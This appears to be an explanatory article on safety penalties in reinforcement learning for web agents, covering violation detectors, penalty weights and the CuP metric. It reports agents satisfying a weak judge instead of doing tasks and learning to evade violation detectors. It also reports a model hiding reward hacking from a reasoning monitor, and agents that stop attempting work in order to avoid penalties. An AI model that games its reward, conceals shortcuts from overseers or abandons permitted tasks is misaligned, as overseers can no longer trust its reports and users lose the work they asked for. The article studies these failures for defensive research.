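# Safety penalties and task rewards in reinforcement learning for web agents

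## Web agents, task rewards and reinforcement learning

A web agent is a language model that acts in a browser or other graphical interface to complete a task for a user. It reads a page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats this until it finishes or hits a step limit. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually reflects only whether the agent completed the task, but an agent can complete a task and still break a rule that matters to the user or the user's employer. A safety penalty is an amount subtracted from the score when that happens, and its effect depends heavily on the training algorithm.

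### One task, step by step

An office worker might ask a web agent to delete a customer's record from a customer-management application whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before deleting anything. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of business web tasks, gives this case as an example of user consent, one of its six kinds of rule. Although the user has already asked for the deletion, the confirmation establishes that the record now on the screen is the right one before the agent takes a step that may be impossible to undo.

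At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. At step 1 the observation is the customer list, and the agent types the customer's name into the search box. At step 2 it opens the matching record. At step 3 it asks the user whether this is the account to delete, and the user says yes. At step 4 it presses Delete, and at step 5 it sees that the name is gone from the list and declares the task done. The full sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, or rollout, and is written τ, with steps t = 1 to T. After the last step, a checker assigns a single outcome reward O(τ), which is 1 if the customer's record is gone and 0 if it is still there.

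A second trajectory is the same except that the agent doesn't ask the question. It searches, opens the record, presses Delete and declares the task done, in four steps instead of five. This is a violation, meaning an action or sequence of actions that breaks a stated rule, whether or not the task gets done.

### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning has to turn such scores into changes in the model's weights. The usual tool is the policy gradient, an estimate of the direction in which to move the weights so that well-scored actions become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe its most common form, which amounts to

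$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s_t for the situation at step t, a_t for the action the agent took, and π for the probability the model gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The advantage, A_t, measures how much better the action or trajectory scored than a baseline. The weights move in the gradient's direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and they move further when the advantage is larger in size. The update is averaged over the N steps in a batch. A language model writes each action as a string of tokens (word fragments), so the update changes the probabilities of those tokens.

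One could multiply by the raw reward instead. With rewards of 0 and 1, only successes would then change the weights. Subtracting a baseline lets failures change them too. It also makes the estimate less noisy, because a success on a task that the agent nearly always completes should hardly change them.

The main algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, trains a second network, the value model V, to predict from the current situation how much reward is still to come. When the only reward is the outcome at the end, the simplest version of the advantage at step t is O(τ) − V(s_t). For example, if the value model predicts 0.6 once the agent has opened the right record, the advantage at that step is 0.4 when the attempt succeeds and −0.6 when it fails. The prediction changes during the attempt, so different steps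 of one trajectory can receive different advantages. PPO also clips its updates. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, for instance 20%, in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with clipping reached an average normalized score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

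Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the value model. That model is typically about as large as the one in training, so it costs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and takes the group's average reward as the baseline:

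$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the division by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale. In the basic version every token of attempt i receives the same advantage. Here is a made-up group of five attempts at the deletion task, with a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49:

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
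|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked, got a yes, deleted the record | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | Deleted the record without asking | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | Deleted the record without asking | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | Opened the wrong record and gave up | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | Asked, got a yes, ran out of steps | 0 | −1.22 |

Training makes every token in attempts 2 and 3 more likely, including the ones that press Delete, even though both attempts broke the rule. Attempt 5 kept the rule, but its tokens become less likely, including the question to the user. Asking the user receives one update weighted +0.82 and another weighted −1.22, so this batch slightly discourages it. Another batch could encourage it, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent asks.

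### Training web agents on outcomes

Web-agent training in 2025 and 2026 has mostly followed this pattern. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended GRPO to whole browser trajectories. Its agents read pages as HTML text and worked in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites that includes a forum, a shop and a code-hosting service. Rule-based programs checked the final state for signs of success and returned a reward of 1 or 0. Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate 9,460 recorded trajectories (behavior cloning). On 165 test tasks, Qwen-2.5-3B's success rate rose from 6.1% to 20.0% with imitation and then to 33.9% with reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 8.5% to 20.6% and then to 44.8%.

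Live websites have no built-in checker for most tasks, so a judge model usually scores the attempts. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) assembled nearly 300,000 tasks, each with a list of criteria, and gave a reward of 1 only when GPT-4o found every criterion satisfied. Its update is simpler than GRPO. It has no baseline, discards failed attempts, and makes every action in successful ones more likely, including any deletion made without confirmation. Training this way raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which works from screenshots, from 26.2% to 42.9% on tasks from websites absent from training.

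Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, ran GRPO on live websites, in groups of five attempts, with GPT-4.1 as the default judge. They assigned each trajectory's advantage to all its turns. Their 4-billion-parameter model started at an average success rate of 39.3% on three live-web benchmarks, reached 52.0% after imitating 412 trajectories, and 68.4% after reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks. In a comparison run with the same starting point as the GRPO run, the agent imitated only its own successes, much as in Bai and colleagues' work. Its success rate fell below 30%, while the GRPO run passed 50%. This suggests that learning from failures matters, although the comparison run also lacked GRPO's filter for uninformative groups.

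The judge matters as well. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model, training rewards went up and measured success went down. The agent had learned to satisfy the judge instead of doing the tasks. (An 8-billion-parameter judge that they had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts did not have this problem.)

Reinforcement learning can also fail to improve a web agent. *MAG* (2026) reports ten attempts at plain GRPO on live sites, with variations that included penalty terms, and none produced a sustained improvement. On most tasks the model never succeeded, and GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) studies a small web agent that was already competent before GRPO. Over 18 runs, GRPO did not credibly improve the agent's skill,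 and higher learning rates reduced it. So when an experiment with a safety penalty ends in low task success, the penalty may not be the cause, and a matching run without it is needed to find out.

### Penalties for format and repetition

Many of these pipelines already include penalties or something close to them. Yang and colleagues give −1 to a trajectory that ends because the agent repeatedly wrote actions the browser could not parse. *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of e-commerce risk investigations, adds 0.02 for each correctly formatted step, subtracts 0.02 for each malformed one, and shrinks the completion reward of trajectories longer than the shortest in their group. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scores single actions against a reference solution, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct format and a penalty for any text after the action's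 closing tag. Bai and colleagues describe a "repetition penalty" that works as a filter, removing from the training data any step that leaves the screenshot unchanged, even when the attempt as a whole succeeded.

These all concern whether software can execute an action, whether the action changed the page, or how many steps the agent took, so none of them is a safety penalty. An agent that presses Delete using the correct format gets full format credit whether or not the user agreed to the deletion.

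They can still affect rule-following by accident. If the deletion agent asked the user to confirm in a chat window outside the page, the screenshot would stay the same, and the repetition filter would remove the one step that made the deletion acceptable. The length discount of Chen and colleagues can also affect whether asking is rewarded. It multiplies the completion reward for the five-step confirmed deletion by 0.95 to the power of one quarter, which lowers it by about 0.013 relative to the four-step unconfirmed one. The extra step also earns 0.02 for correct format, so asking earns very slightly more overall. On a task that takes only two steps without the question, the discount would lower the reward by about 0.025, and asking would earn less than not asking.

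Some action sets give an agent no way to ask the user for confirmation during a task. The 13 browser tools in Yang and colleagues' system include clicking, typing and switching tabs, but none for consulting the user. The agent could ask for confirmation only by ending the attempt with the question as its final answer, and a judge looking for a completed deletion would presumably score that as a failure. This makes the design a poor one for deletions, though it is reasonable for product searches.

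### Why the final state is not enough

Suppose the outcome reward depends only on the application's final state, such as when a program checks whether the customer's record still exists. The confirmed and unconfirmed deletions both remove the record, so both receive O(τ) = 1 and, in the same GRPO group, the same advantage. More attempts or a larger model would not help, because the two trajectories differ in step 3 of the longer one, and the reward depends only on the state after the last step. If the application logged confirmations, the final state would contain the missing information, but the program would still have to check the log.

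A judge that reads the whole history can more easily detect unsafe actions. The judge in Yang and colleagues' pipeline receives the agent's tool calls, its final answer and three recent screenshots, so an unconfirmed deletion would be visible in its input. But the judge is instructed to assess only whether the agent completed the task.

One remedy is to redefine success so that a rule-breaking completion scores 0, which is how the Completion under Policy measure of Levy and colleagues treats it. As a training reward, this would give an agent that deletes the right record without asking the same 0 as an agent that does nothing. Keeping a separate account of violations preserves the difference. The cost, written c_t, is the number recorded for a violation at step t, and C(τ) is the total over the trajectory. Whatever decides that a violation occurred, be it a rule program, a judge model or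 something else, is the detector. The penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of cost counts against the task reward, and the basic form of a penalized reward is

$$R(\tau) = O(\tau) - \lambda\, C(\tau), \qquad C(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

In the unconfirmed deletion, the agent presses Delete at step 3, so c_3 = 1 and every other cost is 0. With an illustrative value of λ = 0.5, the unconfirmed deletion scores 0.5, the confirmed deletion scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.

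R(τ) is still one number for the whole attempt. Plain GRPO would turn it into one advantage and apply that equally to searching, opening the record and pressing Delete, even though only pressing Delete broke a rule. Deciding which actions in a trajectory should get credit or blame for its score is called the credit assignment problem.

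## Detecting violations and scoring them

In the deletion example, setting c_3 = 1 was easy because anyone reading the trajectory can see that the agent pressed Delete without asking. A training run produces thousands of trajectories, too many to check by hand, so a detector takes some part of each one as input and returns a number. The update to the model depends on that number even when it is wrong.

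### Rules that a program can check

Levy and colleagues' benchmark contains rules written for this purpose. The version that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 has 375 tasks in three applications: GitLab, which hosts code; the back office of an online shop; and SuiteCRM, which manages customer records. The tasks have 3,057 rules in six categories, about eight rules per task.

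| Category | Example | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| User consent | Ask before deleting a customer record | 322 |
| Boundary and scope | A sales assistant may not open financial reports | 1,120 |
| Strict execution | Do not invent a bank account when filing expenses | 959 |
| Hierarchy | Keep new code repositories private even if the user asks for public ones | 152 |
| Robustness and security | Ignore instructions hidden in a "Job Title" field | 386 |
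| Error handling | Report a maintenance pop-up and stop | 118 |

The simplest detector is a rule program that reads the current page and the agent's action. For the financial reports, it compares the page's address with a list of forbidden addresses and returns 1 if it finds a match. The result can serve directly as c_t. The program takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and can also block the action instead of recording a cost. It makes errors when the rule as coded differs from what the developer intended. For example, if the application shows the same report inside a dashboard with a different address, the program returns 0. Rules that apply only on particular screens take more work because the developer has to write custom code for each task.

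A program that reads only the current page and action cannot check consent, because pressing Delete looks the same whether or not the user said yes two steps earlier. For that, the detector needs the history. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, gives an exact way to write such a rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{delete}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{yes}(x)\big)$$

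**G** means "at every step" and **O** means "at this or some earlier step", so the formula means that whenever the agent deletes record x, the user has already agreed to deleting it. Without the x, agreeing to the deletion of one customer's record would cover every later deletion.

A program checking this formula can identify the step at which it first became false and assign the penalty to that step. This is harder with other rules. "If a maintenance pop-up appears, report it" allows the agent to report at any later step, so the program can establish a violation only when the trajectory ends, and no single step clearly caused it.

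Levy and colleagues use simpler programs for similar purposes. One searches the trajectory for a given sequence of actions, another counts actions of a given type, and a third finds invented data by comparing everything the agent typed with the correct values. The consent check looks for a message to the user and measures how closely its wording matches a required template. It could therefore count a clear question in unusual words as a violation, and might pass a question that uses the right words but asks about the wrong record.

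The benchmark's simulated user also approves every request. This is harmless when measuring whether the agent asks, but it would be a problem in training, because an agent whose requests are never refused has no chance to learn to stop after a refusal.

### Judge models and risk labels

Some rules are too vague for a program to check. For example, an employer might tell the agent not to share more of a customer's data than a task requires, which can't be reduced to a list of buttons or addresses. A judge model can try to check such a rule by reading it with some or all of the trajectory and returning a verdict or a grade. Its mistakes are harder to predict than a program's, since it may miss one click among forty or accept the agent's own account of what it did. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security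 Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao et al., 2025) tested how well models judge single actions. Trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites by their consequences. SAFE actions, such as typing a review without submitting it, have no lasting effect. LOW actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. HIGH actions, such as posting a public review or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible effects.

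Each model received a page and a proposed action and had to predict the label. Among models with no training on this data, GPT-4o had the best average accuracy, 57.5%. It caught between 24% and 54.5% of the HIGH actions, depending on the test set and on whether it read text or screenshots. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its recall, the share of HIGH actions it caught, rose from 20% to 76%.

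That average combines results that differed between domains, which matters for training on the open web. The fine-tuned model caught 90.2% of HIGH actions on new websites in familiar domains, compared with 66.8% on social and entertainment sites, two domains that Zheng and colleagues had kept out of its training data. Newer models would presumably do better without fine-tuning, but a detector's accuracy on one set of websites is still weak evidence about its accuracy on another.

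Zheng and colleagues intended these labels for a guardrail that pauses the agent and consults the user. A developer could also turn them into costs, for instance 0, 0.1 and 1, but the labels rate an action's risk regardless of whether it breaks a rule. Deleting an account is HIGH even if the user has confirmed it, so confirmed and unconfirmed deletions would get the same cost. Opening the forbidden financial reports would get a cost of 0, because following a link is SAFE in this scheme. The labels are better suited to rating how serious a violation is once another detector has found one.

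PolicyGuardBench, another dataset, labels whole trajectories for policy violations. Such a label could serve as C(τ) and suits rules that depend on several actions together, but it doesn't identify which actions to penalize.

### Learning a detector from compliant behavior

Inverse constraint reinforcement learning trains a detector from expert demonstrations, without a written rule. It assumes that the experts complete tasks as well as they can while respecting some unstated rule. If an agent trained only on task reward earns more reward through a shortcut that the experts never take, the shortcut is probably forbidden. The method trains a classifier to assign high costs to what the agent does and the experts don't, retrains the agent under those costs, and repeats. The classifier takes an encoded trajectory and returns a score, which is higher when the behavior looks less like the experts'.

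The argument depends on the experts being good at the task. *ICRL Safety*, a public code project that applies the method to Levy and colleagues' benchmark, lacks such experts. Its full experiment would fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15 SuiteCRM tasks and test it on five others. Its compliant examples are 81 "safe" trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of these, 79 earned no task reward, and none ended cleanly.

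A run in which the agent never reaches the Delete button provides no evidence about whether pressing it is allowed. A classifier trained on such runs could learn that every deletion is suspicious, whether or not it was confirmed, and that wandering around the application until time runs out is good behavior. Training an agent against that classifier would then teach it to do the same instead of completing its task.

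The project's developers acknowledge that these demonstrations are safe but not near-optimal, and they list two alternatives. One is a single trajectory in which the agent behaves correctly, confirming, deleting and finishing in six steps. The other is a set of 177 human trajectories from WebArena, all of which end cleanly. However, WebArena doesn't attach safety rules to its tasks, so these trajectories show people completing tasks competently without having any such rules to follow.

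The project's safe examples come from the 72-billion-parameter model, while the configuration for violating examples uses a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety prompt. A classifier might therefore separate the two sets very well just by recognizing which model produced each trajectory. The project's page reports no final result, so it doesn't show whether the learned costs improve an agent.

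### Measuring completion and violations together

Once a detector has returned its verdicts, a developer needs to know whether the agent is any good. Levy and colleagues define several measures for this. Let O_i be 1 if the agent passes every success check on task i, and let V_{i,d} be the number of violations in category d during that task. Over n tasks, Completion under Policy is

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} O_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_d V_{i,d} = 0\Big]$$

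The bracketed term is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise, so a task counts only if the agent finished it and broke no rule. Partial CuP replaces O_i with a looser condition, that the agent passed at least one success check. The Risk Ratio ignores completion altogether. For each category, it divides the number of violations by the number of rules:

$$\text{RiskRatio}_d = \frac{\sum_i V_{i,d}}{\text{number of rules in category } d}$$

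In each of five made-up tasks, the agent has to delete a duplicate customer record and add a note to the remaining one, which gives two success checks. It must also ask before deleting and stay out of the financial reports.

| What the agent did | Completed | Violations | CuP | Partial CuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, deleted, added the note | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted without asking, added the note | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
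| Added the note and stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Did nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opened a financial report, deleted without asking, ran out of steps | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent completed 40% of the tasks, but its CuP is 20% and its partial CuP is 40%. Its Risk Ratio is 2/5 for consent and 1/5 for boundaries. If it had done nothing on all five tasks, both Risk Ratios would have been 0, the best possible score, but its CuP would also have been 0, the worst possible. So a low violation rate should always be reported alongside a completion figure.

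Either a weak agent or a broken metric can produce a CuP of 0, so *ICRL Safety* tests its measurement code on scripted agents. An agent that confirms and then deletes must score 1, and agents that delete immediately or do nothing must score 0.

Levy and colleagues tested three openly available web agents running on GPT-4o and counted a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. AgentWorkflowMemory completed 33.8% of tasks, with a CuP of 20%. WorkArena Legacy completed 26%, with a CuP of 15%, and WebVoyager completed 12.8%, with a CuP of 10.3%. On average, about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. When the researchers required a compliant success on all three attempts, no agent scored above 5%. These results show that the gap between completion rate and CuP can be large, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so they don't show how large the gap is for agents in late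 2026.

Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's gap, the smallest of any agent's, to how seldom it reached situations in which the rules applied, so the gap doesn't show that it was the most careful agent. They suggest a similar explanation for why agents rarely broke the boundary rules, even though these are the most numerous category. This makes training curves harder to interpret, because an agent that is getting better at its tasks will reach more Delete buttons, and its violation count can rise even if it behaves the same way at each one.

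CuP also fell from 18.2% on tasks with a single active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed.

### Binary, counted and weighted costs

CuP treats every violation as disqualifying. A training cost can be more graded than that, and there are three common ways to add up what the detector found. A binary cost is 1 if the trajectory contains any violation. A counted cost is the number of violations. A severity-weighted cost multiplies each violation by a weight w for how bad it is:

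$$C_{\text{binary}} = \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_t v_t > 0\Big], \qquad C_{\text{count}} = \sum_t v_t, \qquad C_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_t w_t v_t$$

Here v_t is the number of violations at step t. Suppose opening a forbidden report has a weight of 0.1 and deleting a record without asking has a weight of 1. The agent completes the task in every case below.

| Violations in the trajectory | Binary | Counted | Weighted |
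|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opened a forbidden report five times | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Deleted a record without asking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

With the binary cost, an agent that has already opened one forbidden report receives no further penalty for deleting a record without asking. With the counted cost and λ = 0.5, the five page views reduce the reward to −1.5, while the unconfirmed deletion leaves it at 0.5. Training would therefore discourage the page views much more strongly than the deletion, which is presumably not what the employer intended.

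Costs that count violations also depend on how the rules are written. If one rule requires consent and another forbids irreversible actions, a single deletion can count as two violations. In Levy and colleagues' benchmark, the easy SuiteCRM tasks have 7.0 rules on average and the hard ones 18.6, so an agent equally likely to break any given rule would incur over twice the cost on the hard tasks. Dividing by the number of rules, much as the Risk Ratio does, would remove this difference.

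Severity weights avoid the worst of this, but somebody has to choose them. The weights above imply that ten looks at a forbidden report are as bad as one unconfirmed deletion. Levy and colleagues rank rules by source, with the organization's rules first, the user's preferences second and the task's instructions third. That ranking doesn't establish how many violations of a lower-ranked rule are as bad as one violation of a higher-ranked rule.

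### False alarms and missed violations

All of these costs inherit the detector's errors. Take a binary cost, and let r be the probability that the detector flags a trajectory with a violation and f the probability that it flags a compliant one. For completed tasks, the average rewards are then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{violation}] = 1 - \lambda r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{compliant}] = 1 - \lambda f$$

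The expected penalty for violating exceeds that for complying by λ(r − f), where r is the detector's recall and f is its false-alarm rate. With a perfect detector, the difference would be λ. With λ = 0.5, a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it is 0.33, so the agent still learns to prefer compliance, but from a weaker signal. If the detector's errors were random, a developer could compensate by raising λ to about 0.76.

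This would also make false alarms more harmful, and they can add up over a long trajectory. Suppose the detector checks every step and wrongly flags 5% of them, and the cost is the number of flagged violations. A compliant trajectory of 20 steps then incurs one false violation on average. With λ = 1, its expected reward is 0, the same as for doing nothing. Asking the user for confirmation adds a step, and so another chance of a false alarm.

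Real errors, though, are systematic. Zheng and colleagues found that models often gave a HIGH label to intermediate steps of a consequential task, such as filling in a field of a passport application, when only the final submission has the consequence. Models also labeled a click on "Checkout" as HIGH, although on that site the click didn't place an order. If such a label became a penalty of 1, the agent would incur it on every honest purchase. With λ above 1, the agent would score better by abandoning the cart than by buying what the user asked for.

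Systematic misses have the opposite effect. Suppose that the application offers two ways to delete a record, a Delete button and a bulk-edit menu, and that the rule program watches only the button. In this made-up GRPO group, λ is 0.5, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37:

| Attempt | Flagged | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, deleted with the button | No | 1 | +1.07 |
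| Asked in unusual words, deleted with the button | Yes, wrongly | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| Deleted with the button without asking | Yes | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| Deleted through the bulk-edit menu without asking | No | 1 | +1.07 |
| Gave up | No | 0 | −1.60 |

Training encourages the missed violation and the compliant deletion equally, and it discourages the unusual question by the same amount as the violation the program caught. Raising λ wouldn't help, because the recorded cost of the bulk-edit route is 0 at any weight. A training algorithm that adjusts λ to meet a violation budget has the same weakness, since it can only bring recorded costs within the budget.

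### Learning to evade the detector

An agent can learn to evade a detector without knowing that it exists, as long as it sometimes tries the bulk-edit menu. Suppose that 90% of unconfirmed deletions initially go through the button, where the detector catches them, and 10% go through the menu, where it doesn't. As training shifts these deletions from the button to the menu, the detector's recall on the agent's current behavior falls from 90% toward zero, even though the detector hasn't changed. The number of violations recorded in the training log also falls toward zero.

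Something similar happened to a model's written reasoning at Google. To estimate the effect of training directly on that reasoning, the company analyzed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They concern shortcuts (reward hacking), which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly.

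During training, hacking-related terms came to appear 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have mistakenly concluded that the model had improved a lot. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of training and at most 64% at the end.

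Google also did a comparable run in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was no longer visible. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence about what caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model can learn those from the task reward alone.

A web agent could likewise learn to leave violations out of its reasoning if its judge reads the reasoning along with the clicks. An agent that presses Delete without comment is harder to catch than one that writes "the user hasn't confirmed, but I'll delete the record anyway," so it would be penalized less often for the same act.

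Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage of the report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A safety penalty can't fully follow this policy, because it uses a detector's output in training. Developers can still avoid penalizing the agent's reasoning and base the penalty on what happened in the application. For example, comparing the customer database before and after each step would catch a deletion through either menu, whereas checking for clicks on one button would not.

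Developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to audit a sample of trajectories. If the training detector flags fewer violations over time but the second detector doesn't, the agent has probably learned to avoid the training detector. The two detectors should work differently, because two judge models given the same screenshots may well miss the same violations. For example, one could be a program that reads the database and the other a person who reads the trajectory.

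## Subtracting a fixed penalty from the task reward

The simplest way to use a cost in training is to choose λ at the start and keep it fixed. The agent then learns to maximize the average of O(τ) − λC(τ). If λ is too small, the agent can still score better by breaking the rule, and if λ is too large, an agent that isn't yet good at its task can score better by not attempting it.

### How large the penalty has to be

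Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, derives the minimum for a binary cost. Of all the possible ways to do a task, let V_c\* be the highest task reward that a compliant attempt can earn and V_s\* the highest that a violating attempt can earn. The penalty doesn't affect compliant attempts, and it lowers every violating attempt by the same λ. The best attempt overall is therefore a compliant one when

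$$V_c^* > V_s^* - \lambda, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If following the rule costs nothing in task reward, any positive λ is enough.

Real agents don't always succeed, so it's better to compare average rewards for the deletion task. Suppose an agent deletes the right record in 90% of attempts when it skips the confirmation, but in only 80% when it asks, because asking uses up a step and the agent sometimes runs out of steps. Skipping earns 0.9 − λ on average and asking earns 0.8, so λ must exceed 0.1 for asking to earn more. An imperfect detector raises this threshold. With the 76% recall and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier, the average penalty is 0.76λ for skipping and 0.1λ for asking, a difference of 0.66λ, so λ must exceed about 0.15.

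A developer rarely knows the gap in advance, and it differs from task to task. If a shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward on most tasks but 0.6 on a few, an agent with a λ of 0.3 gets more reward by complying on most tasks but still gets more by cheating on the few. When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so any λ above 1 is enough for every task.

There is no such ceiling if the reward is unbounded, for instance if a sales agent earns a point for every dollar of revenue. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that no fixed penalty can guarantee a permitted choice when the competing values are unbounded. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recommends against penalties for the same reason. It proposes an agent that estimates future reward and future violations separately, finds the actions with the fewest expected violations,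 and picks the most rewarding of those. In the deletion task, this agent would ask and then delete. But if asking carried even a tiny risk of a violation, for instance because the agent occasionally messaged the wrong customer, it would choose to do nothing.

### Why training may not find the best behavior

Shen's condition determines which behavior would score best, but training can only strengthen behavior that the agent already tries. If the agent asks for confirmation in 1% of its attempts, about 95% of GRPO groups of five contain no attempt that asks. When all five attempts in a group delete the record without asking, the penalty subtracts the same λ from each reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the penalty whether λ is 0.2 or 20.

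Shen's own experiments, which used Qwen3.5-4B in simulated tool-calling workflows with λ = 1, include a case like this. One model had already learned to exceed its authorized number of API requests before penalty training began. After that training, it still broke the rules in 34 of 48 test attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for a copy that continued training without the penalty. A λ of 1 was presumably above the threshold, since the task scores Shen reports don't exceed 1, so the more likely problem is that training had not reached the best behavior.

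### When doing nothing scores better than trying

An agent that does nothing completes no tasks and breaks no rules, so it earns 0 whatever λ is. Early in training, that can be a good score. Take an agent that completes 30% of its tasks and breaks a rule in half of its attempts. It earns 0.3 − 0.5λ on average, which is negative once λ exceeds 0.6. More generally, if p is the completion rate and v is the average cost per attempt, stopping beats trying when

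$$p - \lambda v < 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda > \frac{p}{v}$$

Here are the average rewards for three values of λ:

| λ | Skilled agent, skips the question | Skilled agent, asks | Early agent | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0 |

With λ = 0.8, a skilled agent that asks still gets the best score by far, but an agent early in training can't yet do that and could improve its score just by giving up. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.6 avoids both problems.

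Sometimes no such range exists. An even weaker agent that completes 5% of tasks and breaks a rule in 60% of attempts is better off stopping once λ exceeds 0.083, which is less than the 0.1 needed to make asking worthwhile. The developer would then have to make the agent more competent first, for example by imitation, or begin with a small λ and raise it later. (Some algorithms adjust λ automatically to meet a violation budget.)

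A negative average doesn't force the agent to give up, because it could also learn to try more carefully. Which of the two happens depends on what the agent did in each group. In this made-up group, λ is 0.8, the mean reward is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the right record without asking | 0.2 | +1.11 |
| Deleted the wrong record without asking | −0.8 | −1.21 |
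| Deleted the wrong record without asking | −0.8 | −1.21 |
| Asked, then ran out of steps | 0 | +0.65 |
| Gave up at once | 0 | +0.65 |

Training on this group encourages giving up exactly as much as asking. It encourages the lucky unconfirmed deletion even more, because that attempt scored higher than the two that destroyed the wrong record. If the agent that asked had finished in time, asking would have had an advantage of +1.60 and giving up only +0.12. A few compliant successes can therefore make a big difference at this stage, but an early agent produces few of them.

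### The inaction trap

In the inaction trap, an agent avoids penalties by no longer attempting the task. The trap is hard to escape because once the agent gives up on every attempt in a group, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO makes no update. It's also easy to miss in a training log. If the early agent above falls into the trap with λ = 0.8, its average reward rises from −0.1 to 0 and its violation rate falls from 50% to 0, which both look like progress. Only the completion rate, which falls from 30% to 0, shows the problem.

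*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the trap for question answering. A model gets +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If its chance of being right is q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so an ideal model answers whenever q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, it answers whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

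Che and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, gradient training can instead lead to declining every question when answering them all would lose points on average. The decision to answer depends partly on parameters shared by all questions, so training on hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. A model with separate parameters for each question doesn't collapse in this way. Web agents also share weights across tasks, so penalties on hard tasks might well teach an agent to give up on easy ones.

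Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this penalty does little to pull the model back toward answering once it rarely answers, because the pull of the reward and the pull of the KL penalty both shrink in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

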